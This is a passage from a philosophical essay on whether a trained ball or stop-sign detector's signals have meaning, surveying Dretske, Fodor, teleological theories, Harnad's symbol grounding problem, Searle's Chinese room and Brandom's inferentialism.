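Dretske later moved to the view that a signal represents what it has the function of indicating, since a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. But he noticed that this view has a problem too, because it can be unclear what a signal's function is. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards the oxygen-free mud they need. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lure them up to their deaths. That looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but if their function is to indicate the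 direction of the local magnetic field, they are working correctly.

Dretske's remedy was to require that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If an animal can keep learning to recognise food by sight, smell or sound, there is no fixed list of appearances that its signal could stand for, so the signal must stand for the food. Barry Loewer replied that the animal stops learning when it dies, and the list is then complete. His objection applies to a finished detector as soon as it goes into service, because its weights are fixed and it can detect the ball only through the camera. On Dretske's amended theory, its signal may well stand for a set of pixel patterns.

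### Mistakes that depend on correct responses

Fodor's own solution begins with the thought that mistakes are parasitic. Foxes make people think "dog" only because dogs do, and people take the fox for one. If dogs stopped producing the thought, foxes would stop too, but foxes could stop producing it without affecting dogs. On this theory, a signal means *X* if three conditions hold:

- it is a law that *X*s cause the signal;
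- if anything else causes the signal, it does so only because *X*s do, and not the other way round;
- this dependence holds at the present moment, and is not just a matter of history.

The theory's third condition excludes dependence on history, so it isn't enough that oranges set off a detector only because its makers trained it on balls. The exclusion is justified. In Pavlov's experiments, a bell made a dog salivate only because food had done so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean "food".

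So we have to ask what would happen if we broke one of the links now. Engineers can break the link from oranges by retraining the network on pictures in which oranges are left unboxed, and balls will still set it off. They could also break the link from balls by boxing the oranges and leaving the balls unboxed. Or they could remove the network's response to round things, which would break both links. Which link depends on the other varies with the intervention, and the theory gives no rule for choosing an intervention.

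The problem is worse for a detector that relies on a shortcut, such as the large round orange patch that the AIBO robots use to detect balls. If such patches stopped triggering the signal, balls would stop triggering it too, but if someone painted all the balls blue, orange patches would still trigger it. By Fodor's test, the signal then means "large round orange patch", and a robot that chases an orange fruit is making no mistake. Fodor discussed this difficulty for perception in general. It doesn't arise for a network that uses many weak cues, because no single appearance is fundamental. But then there may be no law that all the others depend on, in which case the theory gives the signal no content at all.

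Another objection, from Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that a microelectrode could trigger the brain state for "dog" whether or not dogs do. Likewise, a programmer can write a score of 0.99 directly into a detector's memory. That score doesn't depend on balls, so the second condition fails, as it would for almost any physical device.

### What the signal is for

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is the heart's function. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* follows the usual definition of a trait's function as the effect that explains why evolution selected traits of that type. A heart that stops pumping still has that function, which is why we can say it has failed. Teleological theories of content explain error in the same way. A signal gets its function from its history, and it is mistaken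 when it occurs without the thing it is supposed to go with.

Ruth Millikan, one of the first to develop such a theory, looks at the systems that use the signal. The prey-catching system fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so she concludes that the signal means "frog food". Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the signal. Evolution selected the frog's eyes and brain for responding to a certain look, since they cannot respond to nutritional value, so she concludes that the signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing".

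Fodor objected that evolution can't determine which of these contents is correct. If nearly all the small dark things around the pond were flies, snapping at small dark things was as useful as snapping at flies. The standard reply is that selection depends on what causes success, not just on what accompanies it. The heart's thumping, for example, accompanies its pumping, but hearts were selected for pumping. This reply rules out properties that played no causal role, but the fly's look and its food value both helped cause the frog's success, because the frog got fed by responding to the look. The evolutionary history therefore supports both Millikan's answer and Neander's, and a theorist needs some further reason to prefer one.

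Paul Pietroski invented a case against Millikan's choice. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy seeing red, so each morning they climb a hill to look at something red, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf, because avoiding snorf is what made it useful. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to get to a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence. In *How Frogs See the World*, Schulte distrusts appeals to intuition about such cases and proposes checking whether the contents a theory assigns fit the best scientific explanations of what animals do. That seems a better test for detectors too, since few people have reliable intuitions about them.

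Detectors are trained rather than evolved, but training somewhat resembles natural selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes this comparison for language models and ties the function of a particular set of weights to its role in reducing the loss. The comparison isn't exact, because training adjusts one set of weights instead of picking survivors from a population. But several teleological theorists already allow functions that come from learning within a single lifetime.

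If we accept the comparison, the disagreement between Millikan and Neander reappears. Neander's approach ties the signal to whatever visible features the network responds to, so an AIBO's signal would again mean something like "round orange patch". Millikan's ties it to what the rest of the robot needs, and a kick can only succeed if there is a ball, so the signal would mean "ball". However, the detectors in these robots learned from labelled pictures, and no kick changed their weights. Any selection for successful kicks came from engineers who kept one version of the software and threw out another.

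Theories based on history also have trouble with things that have no history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact physical copy of a person. This "Swampman" would behave like anyone else, but on a strictly historical theory its inner states would not be about anything. If a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a working ball detector, the program would draw the same boxes as a trained detector, but on such a theory none of them would be mistakes. Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first but, as Landau and Keren explain, thinks it can acquire them by interacting with its surroundings and developing stable patterns of success. On his view, learning and design can also provide functions, which makes it easier for the theory to cover machines.

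### Labels, designers and users

A detector has several possible sources of function, and they can disagree. Suppose a robot soccer team orders a detector for footballs. The labellers work fast, and when the white penalty spot is far away and looks round, they box that too. Later a fruit grower gets hold of the finished program and, without changing its weights, uses it to count oranges on a conveyor belt. Whether a box is right depends on where the function comes from:

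| Source of the function | Football | Distant penalty spot | Orange on the belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' intentions | right | wrong | wrong |
| Labels and loss | right | right | unsettled |
| Grower's use | wrong | wrong | right |

Labels and loss share a row because the loss depends on the labels, not on whether the labelled objects are balls. When penalty spots were labelled as balls, weights that produced boxes on them lowered the loss. The training pictures contained no oranges, so the loss neither rewarded nor penalized boxing them.

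The most natural answers here come from looking at the designers' intentions, but intentions alone can't be enough. In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever imagine a perverse programmer who declares that a system's light means "giraffe", although its training points to something else. The declaration doesn't seem to make the light mean "giraffe". At most, a designer's intentions count when the design carries them out.

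Labels have the opposite weakness, because a finite set of them fits many concepts, just as the pictures of the orange ball fitted several rules. Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, consider a set of pictures labelled "kitchen". The pictures could also be labelled "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff". The concept of a kitchen is in the labeller's head, and the pictures convey it only if they vary in every way that kitchens do and have nothing in common except being kitchens.

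Use can change what a device measures. The height of a column of mercury depends on both temperature and atmospheric pressure, so people can use the same glass tube as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. But if every use created a new function, misuse would be impossible. The grower who counts a stray tennis ball as an orange would have some grounds for complaining about the program, but its makers would have better grounds for replying that they never sold it as an orange counter.

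Cappelen and Dever discuss three possible sources of an AI system's function: its designers, its own "survival", and the larger whole it forms with its users. For a ball detector, survival would presumably mean that engineers keep the versions that work. These sources usually agree, because people commission ball detectors, label balls and use the results to find balls. It is then reasonable to call a box around an orange a mistake. The penalty spot and conveyor belt cases show that whether a detection is a mistake depends on facts about people as well as facts about the network. Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem concerns whether a machine could have meaning that does not come from people in this way.

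Looking inside the network still leaves the question of what its signal stands for. Researchers often compare two networks by checking whether they treat the same pairs of pictures as similar, and they have found that larger models increasingly agree. Some conclude that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren object that agreement doesn't determine what the networks represent. Two detectors could agree on every pair because both rely on orange patches. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that larger models offer more chances for accidental agreement and that many of the reported effects disappeared after correcting for this. Landau and Keren recommend tracing how later parts of a network use an internal state. That would help to show which state functions as a ball signal, although in a stand-alone detector the tracing would soon have to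 continue outside the network, in whatever uses the boxes.

### A stop sign detector that is never wrong

In the final chapter of *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever ask what makes a network called StopSignDetector a detector of stop signs. It responds to stop signs, but some other property, which they call S, will fit its responses at least as well. Adversarial images, which someone has altered to fool the network, can have one property without the other. Researchers say that the network misclassifies these images, which is true if it detects stop signs, but if it detects S and the images have S, it has classified them correctly.

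The same goes for the printed baseball that a classifier labelled "espresso". We could say that the label stands for a property that espressos share with certain oddly coloured baseballs, in which case the classifier made no mistake. Whether the label was wrong depends on what it means. Athalye and colleagues took its meaning from the list of classes, so their experiment can't show that it was wrong.

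A description in terms of S may predict the network's behaviour better than one in terms of stop signs, especially on altered images, even if S is an artificial property made up to fit whatever the network does. Anyone trying to attack or repair the network therefore needs to know about S. But the description leaves out the network's failures. If a car drives through a junction, its maker wants to know why the network missed the stop sign, and learning that the sign lacked S doesn't help. Cappelen and Dever argue that AI systems do have contents, and that philosophers can find them by adapting theories of human language and thought. Their account borrows from teleological theories and from Saul Kripke's idea that a name refers to something because of a chain of uses leading back to it. On this kind of approach, the network's signal can be about stop signs because of the network's history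 and surroundings, even if S matches its responses more closely.

### A photograph of a ball

Suppose someone holds a life-size photograph of a football in front of the robot's camera, and the detector draws a box around it. The box is a mistake if the signal means "ball", but correct if it means "ball or picture of a ball". Training gives little help in choosing between these readings, because the training set contained only pictures of balls. Achille and Soatto remark that the only objects in an image are pixels.

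Their paper is about whether a network can learn from finite data which physical thing produced its images. They mainly have identity checks in mind, where an impostor might present a deepfake, but a photograph of a ball poses the same kind of problem. They treat a physical concept as the source of all the data that sensors could collect from an object. That data is in effect infinite, and a training set is a small part of it. A spoof is a different source that has so far produced the same observations. A learner "understands" the concept if, after finitely many observations, it settles on a program that gives the right answer for all the data and never changes it.

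A passive learner, which takes whatever data it gets, cannot permanently rule out spoofs. Its makers can add flat photographs of balls to the training set, but someone can then present a curved print or a screen that shows a moving ball. An active learner can choose what to look at next. If it walks around the object or changes the lighting, a flat photograph soon stops looking like a ball. Achille and Soatto conclude that, for any collection of distinguishable objects, an active learner can tell them apart with some finite series of such actions, so every spoof fails after a certain point. But an outsider can't in general know when that point has come, and has to keep testing.

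Achille and Soatto's positive result depends largely on the assumption that the objects are distinguishable, meaning that some possible observation separates any two of them. They show that a learner with enough control can obtain that observation, but they don't provide a practical way of choosing the actions. The contrast between passive and active learners is still useful, and real robots fall somewhere in between. ARTEMIS's detector works on single images, but the robot also has a depth camera and can move, which give it other ways to tell a ball from a photograph of one.

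Achille and Soatto also prove that networks without loops or repeated steps cannot represent some simple concepts, such as "even number". To represent this concept, a network would have to give every even number a score of at least 0.5 and every odd number a lower score. With the usual building blocks, the numbers that score at least 0.5 must form a finite set of intervals. Beyond the last endpoint, either every number scores at least 0.5 or none does, so the network cannot separate even numbers from odd ones there. It isn't clear that this limits ball detectors in practice, because a digital camera can produce only a finite number of images, although Achille and Soatto argue that the number is so large that treating it as infinite is more realistic.

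A signal can mean "ball" even if a photograph of a ball also triggers it. A good enough photograph can fool a person too, and nobody concludes that the person's thought meant "ball or photograph of a ball". On a teleological theory, the signal can mean "ball" because its function is to guide the robot to balls, however easily a photograph triggers it. Dretske's original theory allows that meaning only if the background conditions exclude photographs.

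Even if the signal means "ball", it doesn't follow that the detector has the concept of a ball. The detector can be right or wrong about balls, much as a thermometer can be right or wrong about the temperature, and nobody thinks a thermometer has the concept of temperature. Philosophers disagree about what more a concept requires, and Millikan regards concepts as abilities. But people can do things with a thought about cats that a detector can't do with its signal. When Mick talks about his childhood dog, Scott may start thinking about his own childhood cat, even though there is no cat in the room and he hasn't mistaken anything for one, whereas a detector's signal occurs only in response to an image.

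## Whether a machine's symbols have meaning of their own

A ball detector prints "ball" next to its boxes because an engineer typed that word into a list of classes. If the engineer had typed "teapot", training would have gone the same way and the program would draw the same boxes, labeled "teapot". So the word seems to get its meaning from the people who read it, whatever the network's internal signal represents. A person's thought about a ball, by contrast, is about a ball whether or not anyone else interprets it.

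### A dictionary in an unknown language

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this contrast to challenge the view, held by many of his colleagues in the 1980s, that thinking is computation. On that view, a system thinks by rearranging symbols according to rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. Harnad asks in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) where the symbols' meanings would then come from.

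He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Each entry leads only to more strings of characters that the learner doesn't understand. A person who already has a language might manage it, as code-breakers sometimes do with ancient scripts, because they know a lot about the world and what people write about. Someone learning Chinese as a first language couldn't start, and a computer that has only symbols is in the same position.

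Defenders of the computational view replied that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world "in the right way", for instance through a camera. Harnad thinks this treats the hard part as routine engineering, when picking out the things that symbols refer to is most of what a mind has to do.

Harnad (1993), in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, points out that proving only one interpretation fitted a set of symbols wouldn't show that the symbols had meaning of their own, since a person outside the system would still be doing the interpreting.

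### From icons to zebras

Harnad's proposed solution starts with the senses and has three layers. The lowest is made up of iconic representations, internal copies that keep the shape of what reaches the eye. A system can lay one copy over another to tell whether two horses look alike and how much they differ, without knowing that they are horses. But it can't use these copies alone to sort horses from everything else, because there are endlessly many copies and they blend into one another.

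The next layer consists of categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from things the system might confuse with them. Harnad suggests that neural networks could learn these features from examples and corrections. The system can then attach a name, such as "horse", to whatever has them.

In the top layer, the system combines names into descriptions. Suppose it can already identify horses and stripes, and someone tells it that

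"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes".

It could then recognise the first zebra it sees. The new word gets its connection to the world from the two old ones, and Harnad thinks the rest of a language could be connected to the world in the same way.

A ball detector belongs in the middle layer. The camera supplies something like an icon, the network filters it for the features that distinguish balls, and the class list supplies a name. Harnad proposed this job for networks in 1990, but he denies that names have any meaning at this stage. A system that reliably produces "horse" in front of horses isn't saying "this is a horse", because it has no "this" or "is" to use in other sentences. He calls its names "an inert taxonomy". The network in the soccer robot ARTEMIS has names for balls, goalposts and other robots, but it can't combine two of them to report that the ball is behind the goalpost, or use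 one to report that there is no ball.

The AIBO software by Mendoza and colleagues illustrates what the top layer would add. In one of their examples, a robot defines a ball as something round and movable. A second robot reports a "pink ball", which it defines as round, movable and pink. The first robot can infer that this is a ball, and so something to kick, even if its own camera can't detect pink. Mendoza and colleagues acknowledge that the inference depends on both robots using "round" for the same thing. And if the first robot can't detect pink, it can connect the word "pink" only to other symbols, as with a word in the Chinese dictionary.

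### Circles, squares and striped horses

Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, tested whether a word can really inherit its connection to the world. They built a small neural network with a "retina" of 7 by 7 units, which responded to pictures of 50 by 50 pixels, and six more input units for names. Both sets of inputs fed the same five internal units, and the outputs had the same layout as the inputs. Ten copies of the network, which differed only in their random starting weights, went through three stages of training:

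1. They received 256 pictures of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles in various sizes and positions, and learned to respond to each with the largest example of its shape.
2. They learned to produce the shape's name as well.
3. They received names without pictures. "Circle" and "square" always came with the new word "symmetric", and "ellipse" and "rectangle" with "asymmetric". The networks had to reproduce both names.

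Cangelosi and colleagues then presented the pictures alone. No network had received the word "symmetric" together with a picture, so if a picture of a circle switched on the "symmetric" unit, the connection must have come through other words. The researchers call learning from examples "toil" and learning from descriptions "theft", because the learner in the second case benefits from someone else's work.

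In another experiment, networks learned names for horses, turtles, stripes and spots. They then learned, from names alone, that a zebra is a horse with stripes and a "sportoise" is a turtle with spots. Control networks in both experiments skipped the stage that connected the basic names to pictures. The table gives the share of correct answers Cangelosi and colleagues report.

| Task, from pictures alone | Full training | Basic names skipped |
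|---|---|---|
| Naming the four shapes | 97% | 15% |
| "Symmetric" or "asymmetric" | 92% | 63% |
| "Zebra" or "sportoise" | 83% | 7% |

Eight of the ten fully trained networks passed the symmetry test, but so did three of the controls. Cangelosi and colleagues explain that circles and squares already produced similar activity in the internal units before any naming, so the category was partly formed and only needed a name. The 7% control figure for the animals is harder to accept. The paper's list of results shows that four of the ten control networks named every zebra correctly. The controls averaged about 61% on zebras and 10% on sportoises, and combining those two averages can't give 7%. Still, none of the controls succeeded with both animals, while eight fully trained networks did.

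The experiments therefore support the modest claim that a network can apply a word to pictures after learning it from other words alone. Cangelosi and colleagues call their model a toy, and it falls well short of Harnad's top layer. The network learned that "circle" and "symmetric" go together, but none of its six words was "not", so it couldn't have represented the fact that a circle is not asymmetric.

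### Words from a child's camera

In the shape experiments, people chose every picture and paired it with the right name, but children learn from messier examples. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child, along with transcripts of nearby speech. The child wore the camera on and off between the ages of 6 and 25 months.

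One part of the network turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance come from the same moment, and less alike if they don't. If a parent says "ball" many times, and a ball is in view more often than it would be by chance, the numbers for the word gradually move towards the numbers for frames with balls in them. Nobody draws boxes around objects or marks which remarks are about something visible, and many of them aren't.

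Vong and colleagues tested the network by giving it a word and four pictures, one of which matched. It chose correctly about 62% of the time on frames from the child's own surroundings, but only about 35% of the time on pictures of objects from elsewhere. Guessing would give 25%. When they trained it on frames and utterances paired at random, it did little better than guessing, so its success depended on words being paired with what the child saw around the time they were spoken.

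This is good evidence that the middle layer doesn't need a hired labeller. However, the network could only watch, whereas a child takes part. In *The role of language in learning grounded representations*, Luc Steels, a pioneer of experiments in which robots develop languages, describes how a child might learn "ball". Parents point at balls and say the word, but the child also asks for a ball and gets one, or has to hand over the ball and finds out whether it was the right thing. Steels thinks such exchanges teach both the word and the category. He considers it almost impossible for a program that only groups similar-looking things to arrive at the category by chance.

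### Searle inside the robot

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that none of this could give a machine understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English for responding to Chinese characters. He knows no Chinese, but by following the rules he produces answers that Chinese speakers can't distinguish from a native speaker's, without understanding any of the conversation. Searle concludes that a computer that gave the same answers wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it would be doing only what he does.

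One response, known as the robot reply, is that the room is cut off from the world. Put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, and its symbols will have something to do with the things they stand for. Searle answers first that this abandons the original claim, which was that running the right program is enough for understanding. He then changes the story so that he is inside the robot. His argument has five premises:

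1. The robot's computer does nothing except manipulate symbols according to their shapes.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could sit in the robot and do the same manipulations.
3. The camera's signals would reach that person as more meaningless symbols, and some of the symbols the person sent out would move the limbs, without the person knowing either fact.
4. The person would not understand what the symbols mean.
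5. If carrying out the program doesn't give the person understanding, it doesn't give the robot understanding either.

Harnad accepts the argument about the original room but thinks it need not apply to a robot. A robot with human abilities would have to turn light into internal states and internal states into movement, and he argues that these processes aren't symbol manipulation. Someone who took over only the symbol manipulation would leave out part of what makes the robot work, so premise 1 is false of the robot as a whole.

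This defence is much weaker for a ball detector. Apart from the lens and the sensor, the soccer system of Lin and colleagues only does arithmetic, and a patient person could do all of it with a pencil. They would end up with a position, a radius and a class number, and might never suspect that these described a ball.

Other critics reject premise 5. They argue that the person is only one part of the robot, and the whole may understand something that no part does, just as a person can understand English though no single brain cell does. Searle answered the same objection about the original room by saying that he could memorise the rulebook, and so contain the entire system, and still not understand Chinese. This reply is less convincing here because the robot also includes a camera, which he couldn't memorise. At most, his story shows that the program isn't sufficient for understanding by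 itself, which leaves open whether the robot understands.

No addition to the robot would have satisfied Searle, because he held that intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about things, is a biological phenomenon that probably depends on its biochemistry, as lactation and photosynthesis do. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, answers that many different materials can carry out photosynthesis. He compares meaning to money, which depends on agreements and not on what coins are made of. Money kept working when the euro replaced the franc and the lira. The comparison is a fair reply to the point about biochemistry, but money gets its value from the people who accept it, and the dispute is over whether a machine's symbols depend on people in the same way.

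### Does understanding have to feel like something?

In 1990, Harnad proposed two tests for a grounded system. Its symbols must combine systematically, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe whatever they refer to. If it passes both, he writes, the meanings of its symbols are intrinsic to the system and not just in the interpreter's head. But he adds that passing does not guarantee that the system has captured subjective meaning.

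By 1993 he had made the reservation much stronger. He says that even a robot whose words and actions nobody could ever tell from a person's could conceivably have no intrinsic meaning. Nobody can prove that grounding is necessary or sufficient for meaning, and he is "merely betting" that a robot with all our abilities would have a mind. In later writing he says the missing ingredient is feeling. To mean that the cat is on the mat, a speaker needs symbols connected to cats and mats, and it must also feel like something to the speaker to mean it.

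Searle's argument relies on a similar thought. His answers look perfect from outside the room, so he can know that he doesn't understand Chinese only from what he notices about himself. If understanding consisted only in what a system can do, his own sense of not understanding wouldn't settle whether he understands.

By contrast, the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman argues in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985) that suitably programmed computers can manipulate symbols that they themselves understand. He thinks that even ordinary computers have a significant part of what human understanding involves, and that the dispute over whether a machine "really" understands is about a definition, though he allows that an ethical question remains.

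Requiring feeling seems too strict for everyday understanding. Someone in dreamless sleep still knows what "ball" means, although they presumably feel nothing. Harnad could reply that the sleeper only has a capacity to understand, and that exercising it involves feeling. That may be right, but then we need a reason to say that a robot with every other capacity only behaves as if it understood. Tests of the robot's behavior can't provide that reason, because Harnad has stipulated that it passes them all. The dispute hardly matters for a ball detector, which fails Harnad's first test before the question of feeling arises.

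### Who put the meaning in?

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, propose a stricter test, the zero semantical commitment condition, which concerns where a machine's meanings come from. A solution to Harnad's problem must not build meanings into the machine at the start, and nobody who already understands the symbols may supply meanings from outside. The machine may have sensors, algorithms and an ability to learn, provided that these contain no meanings themselves. Taddeo and Floridi review eight proposals from fifteen years of research and conclude that all of them break the condition.

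Training a detector on labelled ball pictures clearly breaks the condition that a machine must not get its meanings from people. People decide that "ball" will be a class, choose the pictures, and draw or correct the boxes. Even when an existing detector drew the first boxes, as one did for Lin and colleagues, that detector had learned from other people's labels. Taddeo and Floridi object on the same grounds to supervised networks in general and to the shape experiments, where the trainer already knew what a circle is and told the network which answers were correct. They think removing the labels doesn't help much, because people still build biases into the program and check afterwards whether the groups it has found make sense.

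Christiansen and Chater (1993) attacked Harnad's idea in *Symbol Grounding*, calling it "the Emperor's New Theory of Meaning" in the subtitle. They had argued the year before that any content we ascribe to a network derives from our interpretation of it. Harnad replies with the example of a forager who lives on mushrooms, some of which are mildly poisonous. The poisonous kind looks almost the same as the edible kind, and the forager learns to tell them apart by getting sick. No teacher is involved, and eating a poisonous mushroom is a mistake because it makes the forager sick. A ball detector, by contrast, is corrected using a file of human labels, and missing a ball does it no harm.

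The forager may not meet Taddeo and Floridi's condition, though. They reject another proposal partly because it relies on innate biases, and a dislike of being sick looks like one. A child learning "ball" from its parents would have even more trouble meeting the condition, because the parents already know what the word means. If the condition rules out children, it can't be a requirement for having meaning.

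Freestone argues in *Semantics in robotics* that categories and labels are conventions of human behaviour, which a robot can't extract from a scene that contains no record of that behaviour. His example is an ornamental mug. It looks like any other mug, but nobody in the household drinks from it, and a robot can find that out only by watching the people or being told. Freestone stresses that people have the same limitation. English speakers use "ball" for a cannonball but not for an orange, and anyone learning the word has to learn this from them, because looking at the objects wouldn't reveal it.

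Taddeo and Floridi can accept this, because their condition concerns how to solve Harnad's problem without assuming what needs explaining. They say that the methods they reject may work in real machines. So the labelled pictures show that the detector didn't come up with its category itself, but they don't show that its signal still depends on the labellers. Harnad notes that a grounded robot would keep picking out cats when it used the symbol "cat", whatever anyone took the symbol to mean. A detector would also keep drawing boxes around balls if everyone who spoke English vanished. Its bigger shortcoming is that it can't use the word "ball" for anything else.

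### Robots that invent their own words

By Steels's undemanding definition, a symbol is grounded if there is a method, such as a classifier, for deciding whether its concept applies to an object. A ball detector therefore grounds "ball", and Shakey, a robot from around 1970 that could carry out typed commands to approach a pyramid, had grounded symbols too. But Steels agrees that this doesn't solve Harnad's problem. Shakey's programmers had worked out what "pyramid" and "big" would mean to it, and even when a network learns from examples, people choose the examples and supply the words.

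So he had robots make up both the categories and the words. In his colour guessing game, two robots stand at a table with coloured samples. One privately picks a sample and looks for a colour category that covers it and none of the others. If it has no such category, it creates one around the sample's colour. If it has no word for the category, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado". The other robot hears the word and points to its guess. If the guess is right, both robots strengthen the link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. If it is wrong, they weaken the link they used.

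In one run, 20 agents began with no words or categories. They reached almost total success and developed a shared vocabulary and similar, though not identical, categories. Steels concludes that the symbol grounding problem has been solved, because nobody gave the agents the symbols or their meanings.

The result is impressive and answers the complaint about labels. But people still designed the game, decided that guessing the right sample counts as success, and wrote the rule for creating categories. Taddeo and Floridi object to another learning system, CLARION, because its programmer sets the goals and rewards, and the same objection would apply here. Also, nothing outside the game depends on whether a robot finds the right sample. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi identifies a different gap, the step from symbols that point to things to symbols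 that relate to one another, which is Harnad's top layer. He thinks this step most needs research.

If robots invented their own categories for the objects on a soccer pitch, they might end up with a word for "things that roll when kicked" that covered oranges and excluded flat footballs. The word could be as meaningful as ours, and we would have no grounds for calling it a mistake, but it wouldn't mean "ball".

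### Concepts that the senses don't supply

Sloman argued in a 2007 talk that symbol grounding is both impossible and unnecessary. He regards it as a revival of concept empiricism, an old philosophical doctrine which he rejects. It holds that every concept either comes directly from experience or is a combination of concepts that do.

Sloman's main counterexamples come from science. Nobody has seen an electron, and no list of visible features defines one. Physicists understand the word mostly through the theory it belongs to, which relates electrons to charge, mass, currents and atoms. The structure of a theory rules out most of the things its terms could refer to. Experiments then narrow the range by connecting some parts of the theory to observations. He calls this connection tethering. It holds the theory in place as a whole, so not every word needs its own link to the senses.

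Harnad's approach can explain how words have meaning even for some things that nobody could observe. His example is a "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with a horn that vanishes without a trace whenever anyone turns their senses or instruments on it. He says the phrase is meaningful because "horse", "horn", "vanish" and the other words in its definition are themselves grounded. This works because someone can define the phrase in more familiar words. It is doubtful that anyone could do the same for "electron", since charge is no easier to see than an electron.

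"Ball" seems much better suited to grounding in the senses, because we can see and touch balls, and a detector can pick them out from pixels. But people also know that balls are for playing with, and play has no characteristic look. Children play with balls, sticks and words, and a professional footballer plays for a living. A system could use Harnad's method to learn "striped ball" by combining "striped" and "ball". To learn that a bundle of rags can be a ball, it would also need the concept "game", which seems to depend on ideas about rules, pretending and taking turns. Sloman's view fits the part of the concept that involves play better than Harnad's, which fits the part that the detector has learned.

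### More grounded or less

Mary-Anne Williams and colleagues propose measuring grounding by degree, whereas everyone discussed so far has treated it as something a system either has or lacks. As Mendoza and colleagues describe the proposal, an evaluator rates how well a system's representations correspond to the world on more than a dozen dimensions, including accuracy, robustness, timeliness, expressiveness, adaptability, self-awareness and the handling of uncertainty. Often neither of two systems is better overall, but we can still compare them on each dimension.

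ARTEMIS's network detected balls far more precisely than it detected other robots, so in terms of accuracy its signal for balls is better grounded than its signal for robots, even though both come from the same weights. The network is also timely, because it runs fast enough for a match. It does badly on expressiveness, because it has one label for every ball, and on adaptability, because its weights are fixed.

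Several of these dimensions, however, measure good engineering more than meaning. A smoke alarm, for example, is timely, robust and easy to test. A system could also do well on all of them while people still supplied the interpretation, so the grades don't resolve Harnad's question. Mendoza and colleagues say that a robot which represents a soccer ball by its shape, texture and purpose is more grounded than one that treats "soccer ball" as a single basic symbol. That is plausible for shape and texture, which a camera can check. But if "purpose" leads only to the word "play", and "play" only to the word "game", the robot has gained two more words defined only by other words, like entries in the Chinese dictionary.

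## Whether recognising balls is enough for having the concept

Suppose a detector's signal stands for balls, and would still do so if all the labellers vanished. Many philosophers would still deny that the detector has the concept of a ball, because it can't do anything with the signal except produce it. Others think that reliably picking out balls is a large part of having the concept. Philosophers have mostly had this argument about parrots, pigeons and small children, but it applies to detectors with few changes.

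### Parrots, thermostats and rusting iron

The case against the detector comes from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who published *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* in 1956, and from Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas. Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, imagines a parrot that says "That's red" whenever it sees something red. It may be just as accurate as a person. But a thermostat that turns on the furnace at 60 degrees is reliable too, and so, in its way, is a lump of iron, which rusts in some surroundings and not in others. The argument goes like this:

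1. The parrot, the thermostat and the iron each respond reliably in one way to circumstances of one kind and in another way to the rest.
2. None of them treats its response as a reason for or against anything.
3. A response applies a concept only if the responder can treat it as a reason, which takes a practical grasp of at least some of the inferences that involve the concept.
4. So none of the three applies a concept, however reliable it is.
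5. The inferences that involve a concept connect it with other concepts.
6. So nobody can have just one concept.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Brandom supports it by asking what else could separate a person who reports something red from a well-trained parrot. He thinks "awareness" is an uninformative answer, since here it only means understanding. His own answer is that the parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet", or as implying "That's coloured". These connections are the concept's inferential role. Grasping them is a skill, so a person can do it without being able to state any rules. This argument by elimination works only if there is no better explanation of the difference, and other philosophers have proposed several alternatives.

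### What follows from being a ball

Brandom's example of a report people make simply by looking is "This ball is red". Someone who has the concept of a ball can relate such a report to other claims. If the thing is a ball, it has a far side, it will probably roll when pushed, and a child could play with it. It can't also be a flat disc or a patch of sunlight. If it looks round from several sides or came out of a bag of balls, that is evidence that it's a ball.

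Reasoning with a concept doesn't require formal logic. Sellars held that people who infer "thunder soon" from "lightning now" are already reasoning well, without a hidden premise that thunder follows lightning, because the inference depends on what lightning and thunder are. Likewise, a three-year-old who looks behind the sofa for a ball that rolled there is using the concept well without any "if" or "therefore".

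Sellars also told a story, retold in Brandom's *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, about a tie seller named John. Under his shop's new electric lights, John calls some ties green that turn out to be blue in daylight. He learns to say "It looks green" instead, which expresses his inclination to call the tie green without claiming that it is. A person who suspects that the football by the goalpost is a painted disc can likewise say that it looks like a ball. A detector that gives the disc a low score isn't withholding a claim, because even a high score wouldn't have committed it to one.

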